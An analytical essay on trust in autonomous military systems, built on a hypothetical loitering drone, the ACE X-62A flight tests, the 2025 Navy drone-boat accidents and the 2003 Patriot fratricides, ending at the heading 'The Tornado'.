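# Trust in autonomous military systems: technical performance, choice of targets, and compliance with law and ethics

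## Three things people trust an autonomous system to do

An autonomous system is a machine that performs a task by sensing its surroundings and acting on them without step-by-step human direction. Armed forces use such machines to fly aircraft, steer boats and shoot down incoming missiles. Some of these machines are autonomous weapon systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting the law of war, defines these as weapons that, once activated, select and apply force to targets without further human intervention.

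The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) classifies landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. It also includes the close-in guns that defend warships and some loitering munitions (drones that circle until their sensors find something to attack). The definition doesn't require artificial intelligence, and it excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already picked. It also excludes decision-support systems, which are software that analyses data or recommends targets while a person decides whether to attack. An error in decision-support software does harm only if someone acts on it, whereas an error in an autonomous weapon can do harm before anyone knows that the weapon has found something.

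People who rely on an autonomous military system trust it to function (technical trust), to select the targets its users intend if it selects targets (target trust), and to act within the law and the values set by its designers and users (legal-ethical trust). Each kind of trust needs its own evidence. A system can therefore merit one kind without meriting another, and people can easily grant one kind on evidence that supports only another.

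### A drone and a radar vehicle

In a hypothetical case, a brigade wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar mounted on a truck, but knows only that the truck is somewhere in a rural district. It launches a drone carrying a warhead, which searches the district for up to two hours and dives on whatever matches its target profile, the set of sensed features that a weapon treats as signs of a target. Here the profile combines the radar's radio emissions with the truck's outline.

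Technical trust is trust that the system will work as specified in the conditions where it is used. A drone's motor has to run, its navigation has to keep working under jamming, and its fuse has to fire on impact rather than on the launch rail. Engineers can test all this by flying the drone many times in wind, rain and interference and counting the failures. A drone that fails this way may crash harmlessly in an empty field.

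Target trust is trust that the system will identify and choose the target its users intend. It can fail even when the drone flies perfectly and every part meets its specification. If the enemy bolts a cheap transmitter to an old truck of the right shape, for example, the drone may dive on the truck instead of the real target. Feeding false signals to a sensor is called spoofing, and the ICRC lists it among the reasons why these weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Flight hours don't help users judge whether the drone will choose the right target, but trials with decoys and the kind of civilian traffic that uses the district's roads would.

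A radar is a fairly easy target to choose correctly. The ICRC classes military radars, tanks and warships as military objectives "by nature", so their military character seldom changes between launch and impact, and they tend not to look like civilian objects. A utility truck that soldiers have borrowed is much harder. It is a lawful target only while they use it, and a target profile broad enough to match it will also match similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

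In the final case, the drone finds the real radar. The radar truck was probably among fields when the brigade launched the drone, but an hour and a half later it stands beside an apartment block in a village. The drone works and the target is the one the brigade wanted, but the attack may well be unlawful.

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, and attacking the radar satisfies it. Proportionality is the duty to refrain from an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The apartment block is relevant to this duty. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to avoid or reduce civilian harm, such as verifying the target or calling off the attack when the facts change. With an ordinary missile, someone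 makes these judgements about a known target at a known time. The user of an autonomous weapon knows neither, so in the ICRC's view the commander must be satisfied when activating it that every strike it might make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful.

Legal-ethical trust is trust that the system's behavior will stay within the law and the values set by its designers and users. As the ICRC insists, the legal duties fall on the people using the weapon. A drone can't itself obey or break the law, but what it does can put those people in breach.

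The three forms overlap somewhat. According to the ICRC, a weapon's performance depends on a series of steps: the profile has to describe a genuine military objective, the sensor has to detect the features in the profile, the software or fuse has to trigger correctly, and the strike has to land where it should. A sensor fault is a technical failure, even though its visible result is a wrong target. A profile that fits civilian trucks is a failure of target selection even though every component passed its tests, and it becomes a legal problem too once a commander activates the weapon where such trucks are likely to pass. Investigators therefore have to find out which step failed, because they can't tell the form of failure from the wreckage alone.

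### Trust, trustworthiness and the gap between them

Trust is willingness to depend on someone or something when a failure would do harm. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that would justify trusting a system, whether or not anyone does. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) credits a 1995 model by the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman as one of the first to separate the two explicitly. They also put willingness to be vulnerable at the centre of the definition of trust.

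In *Trust in automation* (2004), a research review, the engineers Lee and See prefer to define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They do so because reliance is a poor measure of trust. Whether someone switches a machine on also depends on workload, self-confidence and whether there is time to engage it. For example, an operator who doubts the radar drone may still launch it because nothing else is within range.

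Calibration is the match between how much people trust a system and how trustworthy it is. Overtrust is more trust than the system's capabilities justify, and distrust is less. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

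The cruise ship is also a case of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice, or the absence of a warning, over other evidence. In *Trusting machine intelligence* (2023), Michael Mayer, a defence researcher in Norway (not the Mayer of the 1995 model), describes a study of pilots with a computer aid for de-icing. They did better than pilots without the aid when its advice was correct, and worse when it was wrong. Mayer adds that people often start out expecting machines to work perfectly, then over-correct after an error, going from overtrust to distrust.

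Lee and See's terms "resolution" and "specificity" are also useful for describing trust in weapons. Resolution is how finely trust tracks capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the machine can do produces only a small change in how much people trust it. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. An operator with high functional specificity might trust a drone's navigation fully and its truck recognition hardly at all. With high temporal specificity, the same operator would trust the recognition less at dusk. An operator with neither kind of specificity has one level of trust for the whole drone, which is unlikely to be right for all of its functions.

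Some philosophers and engineers object that nobody can trust a machine at all, only rely on it, because a machine has no intentions and cannot betray anyone. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) answers with what it calls the duality of trust: people rely on the technology, and they also trust its supplier. Balis and O’Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, keep the word but strip out the motive, so that positive expectations about the machine's behaviour are enough. For technical trust and most of target trust that seems fine. It is less comfortable for legal-ethical trust, where intentions do matter, and where they belong to the people who wrote the profile, chose the district and set the two-hour limit. (Heather Roff and David Danks go further and argue that soldiers need to trust an autonomous weapon's own values and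 dispositions.)

### Other ways of dividing trust

The division of trust into technical, target and legal-ethical kinds is provisional but useful for sorting evidence. It is not an established psychological scale, and researchers who study trust in machines usually divide the subject differently.

Lee and See sort trust by the kind of information it is based on. Performance information concerns what the automation does, including its record, reliability, and ability. Process information concerns how it operates and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose information concerns why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended. Lee and See fitted fourteen earlier accounts of trust, most of them about trust between people, into these categories, which is decent evidence that the scheme is not arbitrary.

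Each of these three kinds of trust can rest on information about the system's performance, process or purpose. For trust in the radar drone's choice of targets, a hit rate from trials is performance information. Knowing that the software weighs radio emissions more heavily than shape is process information, from which the operator can infer that a transmitter on an old truck will probably fool it. Knowing that the designers built the target profile for desert warfare is purpose information, and a reason to doubt the drone's choices over a village. Lee and See report that trust with a single basis tends to be volatile, while trust with several can be quite stable. An operator who trusts the drone's choice of targets only because of its high hit rate is therefore likely to lose that trust after the first bad strike.

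They also observe that people infer a sound process from good performance, and good intentions in the designer from a sound process. These inferences are sometimes sensible, but they could also lead a crew to believe, after a hundred flights without problems, that the drone will recognise a decoy, even though none of those flights tested this.

In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, the psychologists Malle and Ullman (2023) gave people 62 words and phrases connected with trust and asked whether each was closer to trusting an agent's capacity or to trusting it personally. They expected two clusters and found four: capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. In a later study, 92 people sorted 41 terms into as many groups as they liked, from two to six. About three quarters chose four or more, and the pattern supported adding benevolence as a fifth dimension.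 The five dimensions belong to two broader ones, performance trust (reliable, competent) and moral trust (ethical, transparent, benevolent).

The finer distinctions are less reliable when people rate an actual robot or person. Scores on the subscales tend to rise and fall together, with correlations often above 0.5, and statistical analysis usually finds only the two broad factors. Malle and Ullman reply that the subscales can still move separately. In one experiment, news about an agent's kindness changed ratings of benevolence more than the other ratings. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), which concerns trust in human experts who use AI, sensibly cautions against treating an effect on one dimension as a change in trust as a whole.

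On this scheme, technical trust is clearly performance trust, legal-ethical trust is mostly moral trust, and target trust involves both. Matching a radio emission to a list takes competence, but deciding that the source is a military objective requires, according to the ICRC, an assessment that involves values. This overlap hardly matters for a household robot, but for a weapon it is the main reason to keep target trust as a separate category. A two-way split would group choosing a wrong target with either motor failures or bad character, and it is not much like either. On Malle and Ullman's questionnaire, people can also answer "Does Not Fit" to any item, and they do so more often on the moral items when the robot is simpler. A crew might reasonably give that answer about the drone's sincerity and still have strong views about the sincerity of the firm that sold it.

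The philosopher Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, applies Malle and Ullman's distinction to weapons. One system finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them capably and reliably, but does not account for nearby civilians. Another strikes less reliably because its designers built in safeguards that hold it back when the collateral damage would be high. Proportionality often requires an attacker not to strike, so the system that is less reliable at striking may be the more ethical one. Wood considers the question of which system is "more trustworthy" flawed, because it puts several qualities on one scale.

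An obvious reply is that if the specification tells a drone to hold fire near civilians, a drone that does so is working as specified, and a fair measure of reliability would count that as a success. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* leans in this direction by discussing reliability in relation to the duty of distinction. The reply is a good one, but it shifts the disagreement to how much restraint to specify, and an army that counts only destroyed radars will still score the restrained drone lower. Wood's point also holds only where the safeguards cause the missed strikes. A drone that turns back because of a loose cable deserves no moral credit, but a bare tally of strikes does not distinguish it from one that held fire near civilians.

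Wood's more contentious claim is that trust does not require transparency, since people trust each other without seeing into each other's minds. On this view, an opaque system could earn trust as capable, reliable and even ethical if it always worked in tests across many conditions and always held back when the target was unclear. The ICRC holds that using a weapon whose output users cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to firing blind. Wood also regards a fundamentally unpredictable weapon as impermissible, but they disagree about whether a long record of good behaviour can replace an explanation. It plausibly can for technical trust, but relying on it for target trust is riskier because the enemy can create situations that the tests did not cover.

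### What happens when the three are multiplied

A lawful attack on the intended target needs all three things to go right, so the chances multiply. Suppose that the drone works on 95 per cent of launches, that when it works it picks the right target 90 per cent of the time, and that when both of those hold the attack is lawful 97 per cent of the time. (The numbers are invented.) Then:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.97 ≈ 0.83

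Each figure is fairly high on its own, but about one launch in six still goes wrong. Each figure after the first is conditional on the ones before it. The 0.90 covers only drones that didn't crash, and the 0.97 covers only attacks on the right truck. A staff officer who knows only the 0.95 therefore knows rather little about the outcome of a launch.

The 0.83 figure combines different kinds of failure. The table shows the results of 100 launches for the drone as built and for each of two modified versions. One version has better engineering, which raises the first figure to 0.99. The other has a rule to hold fire in doubtful cases, which stops 20 attacks: eight on wrong targets, two that would have been unlawful, and ten with neither problem.

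| Outcome of 100 launches | As built | Better engineering | Holds fire when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to function | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Holds fire | 0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Strikes the wrong target | 9.5 | 9.9 | 1.5 |
| Strikes the right target unlawfully | 2.6 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Strikes the right target lawfully | 82.9 | 86.4 | 72.9 |

Better engineering raises the success rate but also slightly raises the number of wrong targets hit, because more drones survive to reach one. The rule lowers the success rate by ten points and cuts harmful strikes from about twelve to about two. These figures illustrate Wood's argument. Which version a commander should prefer depends on what the wrong targets are. The rule may not be worth hitting ten fewer radars if they are mostly decoys, but it is hard to argue against if they are lorries with families in them.

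Failures also cluster. Suppose the legal figure stays at 0.97, but half the launches take place on quiet days, when the drone works 99 per cent of the time and then picks correctly 98 per cent of the time, and half under heavy jamming, when the figures are 91 and 81 per cent. The average chance of a good outcome is still about 0.83, but it is about 0.94 on a quiet day and 0.71 under jamming, and the brigade will mostly be fighting under jamming. Using many drones makes this worse. If ten drones each had a 10 per cent chance of picking wrongly and erred independently, the chance of all ten doing so would be one in ten billion, but if they share software that a single decoy can fool, it could be close to one in ten.

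The 0.97 differs from the other two numbers because lawfulness is partly a judgement, whereas engineers can count crashes and analysts can usually establish afterwards what a drone hit. The ICRC says that the definitions of combatant and military objective are hard to reduce completely to a formula. Proportionality compares expected civilian harm with expected military advantage, which share no unit. It is judged on what was expected at the moment of decision, so an attack can be lawful even if civilians die, or unlawful even if by luck none do. If the brigade's strike is part of a coordinated attack on the whole air-defence network, the ICRC accepts that the commander may weigh the radar's destruction in the light of that larger attack. This might justify a risk to the apartment block that an isolated strike would not. Two competent lawyers could therefore score the same hundred attacks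 differently. Each attack must also be lawful in itself, so 97 lawful attacks do not excuse the other three.

### Whose trust

Balis and O'Neill hold that military AI needs trust at every level, from operators and commanders to political leaders and the public. These groups see different evidence and need each form of trust to different degrees.

Operators are familiar with their systems. Wood compares them to pet owners, who often trust an animal more than an animal psychologist would, and to tank commanders, who can feel that something is wrong with their vehicle before they can say what. This feel is real, but it comes from what happens often. A crew that has launched the radar drone two hundred times knows how the motor sounds when it is about to fail, but may never have seen the drone encounter a radar next to an apartment block. Wood concedes that familiarity does not directly enable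 operators to predict behaviour.

Commanders are responsible for the attack, so they need all three forms of trust. What they need also varies with the mission. In another of Wood's examples, peacekeepers find a highly lethal drone deeply untrustworthy, while a regular unit fighting a comparable army trusts the same drone. Regulators and legal reviewers may never fly the drone, so they depend on documents such as test reports, an account of the target profile, and perhaps an assurance case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a stated use).

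Allies may differ in how much they trust autonomous systems. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) define trust only as confidence that a system is reliable and able to do its tasks, which leaves out legal-ethical trust. Even on that definition, they expect trouble in coalitions such as NATO if commanders from some countries are more reluctant than others to use AI-enabled systems. The evidence they cite on national attitudes is mixed. In a survey of 18,000 adults, 70 per cent of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, against 25 per cent of Americans, but in a study of attitudes to robots, the Americans were the most positive group. An ally may also trust a drone to work but object to the rules under which its partner launches it.

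The public learns about autonomous military systems mostly from news reports. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) found considerable opposition in Britain and the United States to lethal autonomous systems. Opposition fell significantly when the question described a context for their use and did not present it as a matter of life and death or of removing the human from the decision. It is therefore hard to tell which form of trust such polls measure. People's acceptance of an autonomous supply truck is some evidence of whether they expect it to work, but very little evidence of whether they would let it choose whom to attack.

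## Flight tests of an AI fighter pilot and sea trials of drone boats

Armed forces build technical trust mainly by testing. They run a machine, record what goes wrong, fix it and run it again. In the United States this went well for an AI that learned to fly a fighter jet, but badly for the Navy's drone boats, which stalled, collided and capsized a towboat between May and July 2025.

### From a simulator to the X-62A

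The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started its Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) in 2019. Its test problem was the dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft within sight of each other. In August 2020 several teams' AI agents fought each other in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, five matches to none. According to The Washington Times (2024), nobody had by then trained that agent to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. A reckless manoeuvre endangers nobody in a simulator, so the win was evidence of skill but little evidence that people could safely fly alongside the agent.

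DARPA skipped the planned next step of flying small-scale aircraft, which saved a year or more. In December 2022, developers loaded their software into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes flights from varied starting positions against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons and a safety pilot on board to take over if anything went wrong. The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulator results.

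Over the following months, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). Engineers sometimes produced a new version of the flight-control software within a day.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that is their combined speed, they were little more than a second apart. A safety pilot can't do much in that time, so the safety of the passes depended heavily on the software's rules and the team's gradual build-up.

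Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the AI flew the dogfights safely, but it does not cover all 21 flights or show how often the AI won. Officials withheld the win-loss record on national security grounds, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). In the same article, James Valpiani, the Test Pilot School's commandant, says that no route yet exists for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

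### Measuring whether the pilots trusted it

Under the ACE concept, the AI would fly the dogfight while the human in the cockpit managed the wider battle. A pilot who keeps checking on the AI can't do that. The University of Iowa therefore flew Air Force test pilots in L-29 jet trainers with sensors that recorded their physiological responses, hoping to detect whether they trusted the AI without asking them.

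Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a set of slides from the contractor SoarTech, borrows a simple test for misplaced trust. Let P(auto) be the chance that the software succeeds at a task, P(man) the chance that the pilot succeeds by hand, and P(trust) the pilot's own estimate of P(auto). Then:

- overtrust: P(trust) > P(man) > P(auto)
- distrust: P(trust) < P(man) < P(auto)

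Suppose that a pilot would win 60 per cent of fights by hand and the software would win 50 per cent. A pilot who believes the software would win 70 per cent will wrongly hand over control. If the software would win 75 per cent and the pilot believes it would win 90, handing over is still the right decision, so the test does not count the error. The test measures something narrower than calibration in Lee and See's sense, but probably more useful in a cockpit.

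SoarTech tested a virtual-reality display to correct such errors. It showed whether the AI classed its position as attacking or defensive, showed its estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and warned of hard turns. Pilots found the attack-or-defence indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The win estimate was hard to compute and useless unless reliable. The AI revised its assessments more than once a second, so the display had to update less often. Taylor warns that a poor display can reduce trust in software that flies well, and that calibrating pilots' trust sometimes means telling them to trust the software less.

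*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports a later experiment, partly funded by ACE, in which a system guided pilots' attention during live combat manoeuvres. Trust and task performance rose, and workload fell. However, the autonomy was only simulated. Higher trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted too little before, so the better performance and lower workload are more persuasive evidence that the system helped.

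USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, had 17 military aviators do several tasks at once in a simulator and found that how much they said they trusted the automation was not enough to predict how much they used it. This supports ACE's decision to monitor pilots' eyes, hands and heart rates, although a pilot's heart rate may rise in a dogfight for reasons that have little to do with the software.

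A Canadian study gives the clearest picture of how trust changes during a flight. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 200 hours of tests of a small plane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. They compared the crew's trust with a threshold, the level of trust the crew needed to leave the autopilot alone. In cruise, the autopilot held its course better than the test pilot did, and trust slowly rose. During take-off and landing, the threshold rose sharply, and the pilot kept a hand over the disengage switch. Pilots also accepted more violent test manoeuvres when flying by hand, even though they knew the autopilot had finer control.

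Only two pilots and three engineers took part. They rated their trust afterwards from recordings, and most of the researchers worked for Ribbit, the company that made the autopilot. Still, the moving threshold supports Lee and See's warning against judging trust by reliance, since a pilot may take over simply because the danger has increased.

### Towards aircraft with nobody on board

By July 2026 the Air Force had fitted standard F-16s with a kit that leaves the jet's core software unchanged and lets the pilot flip a switch between human and AI control. In DARPA's announcement (2026), Valpiani, by then a programme manager at the agency, says that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform, and how far anyone could trust it, in the confusion of a real war.

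In tests that ended in April 2026, the X-62A used an infrared sensor to find and intercept a crewed T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. In the earlier dogfights, human operators had locked on to the target while the AI flew. In these tests the AI did both, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. Picking out one known jet over a test range is a very easy form of target selection, but it means the programme now involves trust in the AI's choice of targets as well as in its technical performance.

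The Air Force wants this kind of software for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed fighters now in development that will manoeuvre on their own while taking direction from crewed jets. These aircraft will have no safety pilot, but every X-62A flight tested the AI with a human aboard who could switch it off. A record of safe X-62A flights is therefore weaker evidence about the AI alone than about the AI and pilot together. The evidence is considerably stronger because no pilot switched the AI off during the dogfights, and it would be stronger still if the Air Force also published how often pilots did so on the other flights.

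### The Navy's boats in 2025

The US Navy wanted swarms of drone boats that could operate without human command. These are harder to develop than the drone boats Ukraine has used against Russia's fleet, which are mostly remote-controlled and cost about $250,000 each.

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 boats running Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and went idle, and crews spent the night towing them to shore. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, which quotes The Wall Street Journal's account, adds that four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Going idle is a sensible response to bad inputs when one boat is alone at sea, but 30 idle boats endanger everyone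 else in the exercise.

On June 23 a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy's preliminary finding was that the drone had received an "inadvertent command". The Navy did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical fault.

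Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* quotes a longer account. According to this account, the drone ran software from the contractor L3Harris, and crews were supposed to leave its autonomy mode off until they were well out to sea, but the mode came on anyway. It required the boat to stay 80 metres away from every other object, a reasonable rule in open water that the boat could not follow while under tow. The boat swerved to move away from the vessel towing it, and the captain had no means of taking control. If this is right, the avoidance rule worked as written, and the failure was that the mode came on too early and there was no way to stop it.

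In July, one boat stalled during a test, and while officials were trying to fix the software, another boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. The boats were made by two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. Reuters, which obtained the videos, reported that both the capsizing and the collision were caused by a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software. Its source for this was one anonymous person with direct knowledge, and the Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. The explanation is plausible because one company built the hull and another could supply the software that steered it, and faults are common where separately built systems connect.

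After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Pentagon also put the Navy office that bought the boats under review, and the deputy defence secretary, Steven Feinberg, questioned whether some of what the office was buying was worth the money. The accidents don't explain all of the upheaval. The Navy had already dismissed the office's admiral over a complaint to its inspector general. In March 2025, before any of these trials, Congress's auditors had finished a classified report that criticised how the Navy organised its uncrewed programmes. The Maritime Executive's *GAO* attributes the Navy's decision in late 2025 to merge about 200 projects from 25 offices to that audit.

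The Navy was soon willing to depend on drone boats again. In July 2026, three of Saronic's Corsair boats struck a naval base at Bandar Abbas in Iran, the first American use of sea drones in combat, and BlackSea's boat took part in its first live-fire exercise, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). In September, the Navy ordered 30 larger uncrewed vessels at around $40 million each, Ceder (2026) reported in *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*. Lattice was also used again, in a demonstration for the Navy that lasted about three and a half hours and included responses to system failures. None of these announcements gives a count of trials and failures, which would be needed to show that the boats had become more dependable.

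### What a run of clean tests can prove

Suppose that a boat completes n trials without a failure. If every trial has the same chance p of failing, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes a clean run only 5 per cent likely:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
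|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 14 per cent after 20 trials is an upper bound on the boat's failure rate, not an estimate of it. A boat that failed one time in seven would complete 20 trials without a failure only about one time in twenty, so testers can be fairly confident that theirs fails less often. For long runs the bound is close to 3/n, where n is the number of trials without a failure, so it takes about 3,000 such trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials.

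Few military programmes can afford 3,000 live flights. Lockheed Martin reports 27 successful intercepts by the X-62A but not the number of attempts. If every attempt succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 10 per cent. But intercepts on the same flight share the same weather, sensor and software, so they aren't really independent. Counting the eight flights instead gives a bound of 31 per cent.

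An Anduril spokesperson told Reuters that failures of its products were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that its Altius drone had flown more than 2,000 hours, but didn't give the results of those flights. The spokesperson also called test failures a natural and intentional part of development. This is partly fair, because engineers who push a machine to its limits want it to break, so their failure count will overstate how often it breaks in normal use. The argument wouldn't apply to the June capsizing, which involved another company's software and a boat under tow in a harbour.

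The formula assumes that p stays the same, but new software may change it, so the X-62A's 21 flights were not 21 trials of one system. Strictly, the count should restart with every change. Engineers rarely go that far, because old engine tests are still useful after a change to the radio. But they need a reason to think that the change can't affect what they tested before. This is hard to show with machine learning, because retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change.

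A change of environment can invalidate the bound in the same way. If a drone boat completes 3,000 trials in calm water without a failure, but a tenth of its wartime missions meet heavy seas, where it fails one time in five, its overall failure rate in war is at least 2 per cent. That is twenty times the 0.1 per cent bound from the trials, which were sound but covered only calm water.

A computer can simulate thousands of fights overnight, but the resulting bound applies to failures in the simulator, and someone still has to show that the simulator predicts real flights. In a 2025 project called Have Remy, Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin trained an AI to dodge missiles in simplified, randomised simulations, then flew it in the X-62A to see whether the skill carried over, according to Aerospace America. In one flight the AI detected and evaded a simulated missile. A few such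 flights can reveal a bad simulator, but they can't establish that a rare failure is as rare in the air as in simulation.

### Tate's case against built-in trust

Test counts leave out the people who will use the machine. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government, calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

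1. When people use it correctly, it dependably does its job well.
2. When people use it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
3. The people meant to work with it dependably use it correctly.

The condition about users is unusual. Tate gives the example of a self-driving car that needs its driver to act suddenly after hours of boredom. People are very bad at that kind of monitoring, so the car isn't trustworthy even if its software meets every specification. Tate also cites AI that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but, in ordinary clinics, raised costs without finding more. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. This is a reason for caution in generalising from the X-62A tests, where the safety pilots were professional testers watching for trouble. The June boat also did badly on this condition, because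 its autonomy mode could come on unnoticed and the captain couldn't turn it off.

Tate mainly argues that designers can't "build in" trust with features such as transparency, as they can build accuracy into a watch, because trust also depends on who is doing the trusting. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max after its long grounding, it publicised that the captain's wife was on the first flight. This may have reassured passengers, but it was irrelevant to regulators. Similarly, an explanation that helps an operator decide when to rely on a drone won't satisfy an official who has to approve the whole fleet. Tate expects that finding what works for each group will often take trial and error with users.

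In one of the papers that Tate criticises, Konaev and colleagues write of building trust into systems, though they also call such features necessary but not sufficient and ask for more research on the humans involved. Tate accepts that designers have to plan for human use from the start, so the disagreement is partly about wording. The remaining difference is Tate's claim that good design and testing don't produce justified trust until someone turns the results into an argument that a particular audience can check.

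That argument is the assurance case, already routine in safety engineering and cybersecurity. It has to specify whose confidence it is meant to win, how much confidence the decision requires, and how much the evidence supports. For the harbour tow, an assurance case might have started from the claim that a crew can safely tow the boat out to sea, and then divided it:

- The autonomy mode cannot start the engine inside the harbour.
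- If the engine starts anyway, the towboat's captain can stop it.
- The crew can always tell which mode the boat is in.

Each line needs its own evidence, such as a test of the lockout or a drill with the stop switch, and a hundred trouble-free runs at sea would support none of them. When software changes, the structure also lets engineers see which claims depended on the old version and repeat only those tests. It also suits a gradual build-up like ACE's, since Tate wants a separate case at each decision to go further. Trying a defensive manoeuvre with a safety pilot aboard requires much less evidence than sending the aircraft out with no one aboard.

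An assurance case can still be wrong. The people who write it may leave out a failure that matters, and a company arguing for its own product has a motive not to look hard for one. Tate leaves the question of how much confidence is enough to the authorities who weigh the risks and benefits. The method also can't supply missing evidence, and a lack of evidence was Valpiani's difficulty with certifying machine learning in 2024.

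Tate expected in 2021 that developers would soon have systems held back less by their own flaws than by people's inability to tell how trustworthy they were. That fits the X-62A fairly well, but the Navy's boats didn't work reliably in 2025, which is a more basic problem. An assurance case could at most have prompted someone to ask, before the tow left the harbour, who could stop the engine.

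## The Patriot missile battery that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people aboard. In a separate incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar. Unlike the Navy's drone boats, which didn't work properly, Patriot's missiles worked well in Iraq but hit the wrong targets.

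A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where the crew watches a display. The computer follows each object the radar detects (a "track") and classifies it by its flight path and other features. Possible classes include aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions. The battery can also use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which it sends a radio challenge and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers with a code. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder won't answer, just as an enemy missile won't.

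Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon system under the ICRC's definition.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where misidentification is much more likely. Hawley's early studies found its algorithms too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning they couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode.

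That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. The Army first claimed 45 interceptions out of 47, but congressional auditors later concluded Patriot had destroyed only 9 per cent of the Scuds it engaged, according to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003). One Scud that got through killed 28 soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, traces that failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a patch, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system so long without rebooting it. In Hawley's view, the Army nevertheless came home complacent and began to rely on automatic mode without good reason.

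### The Tornado

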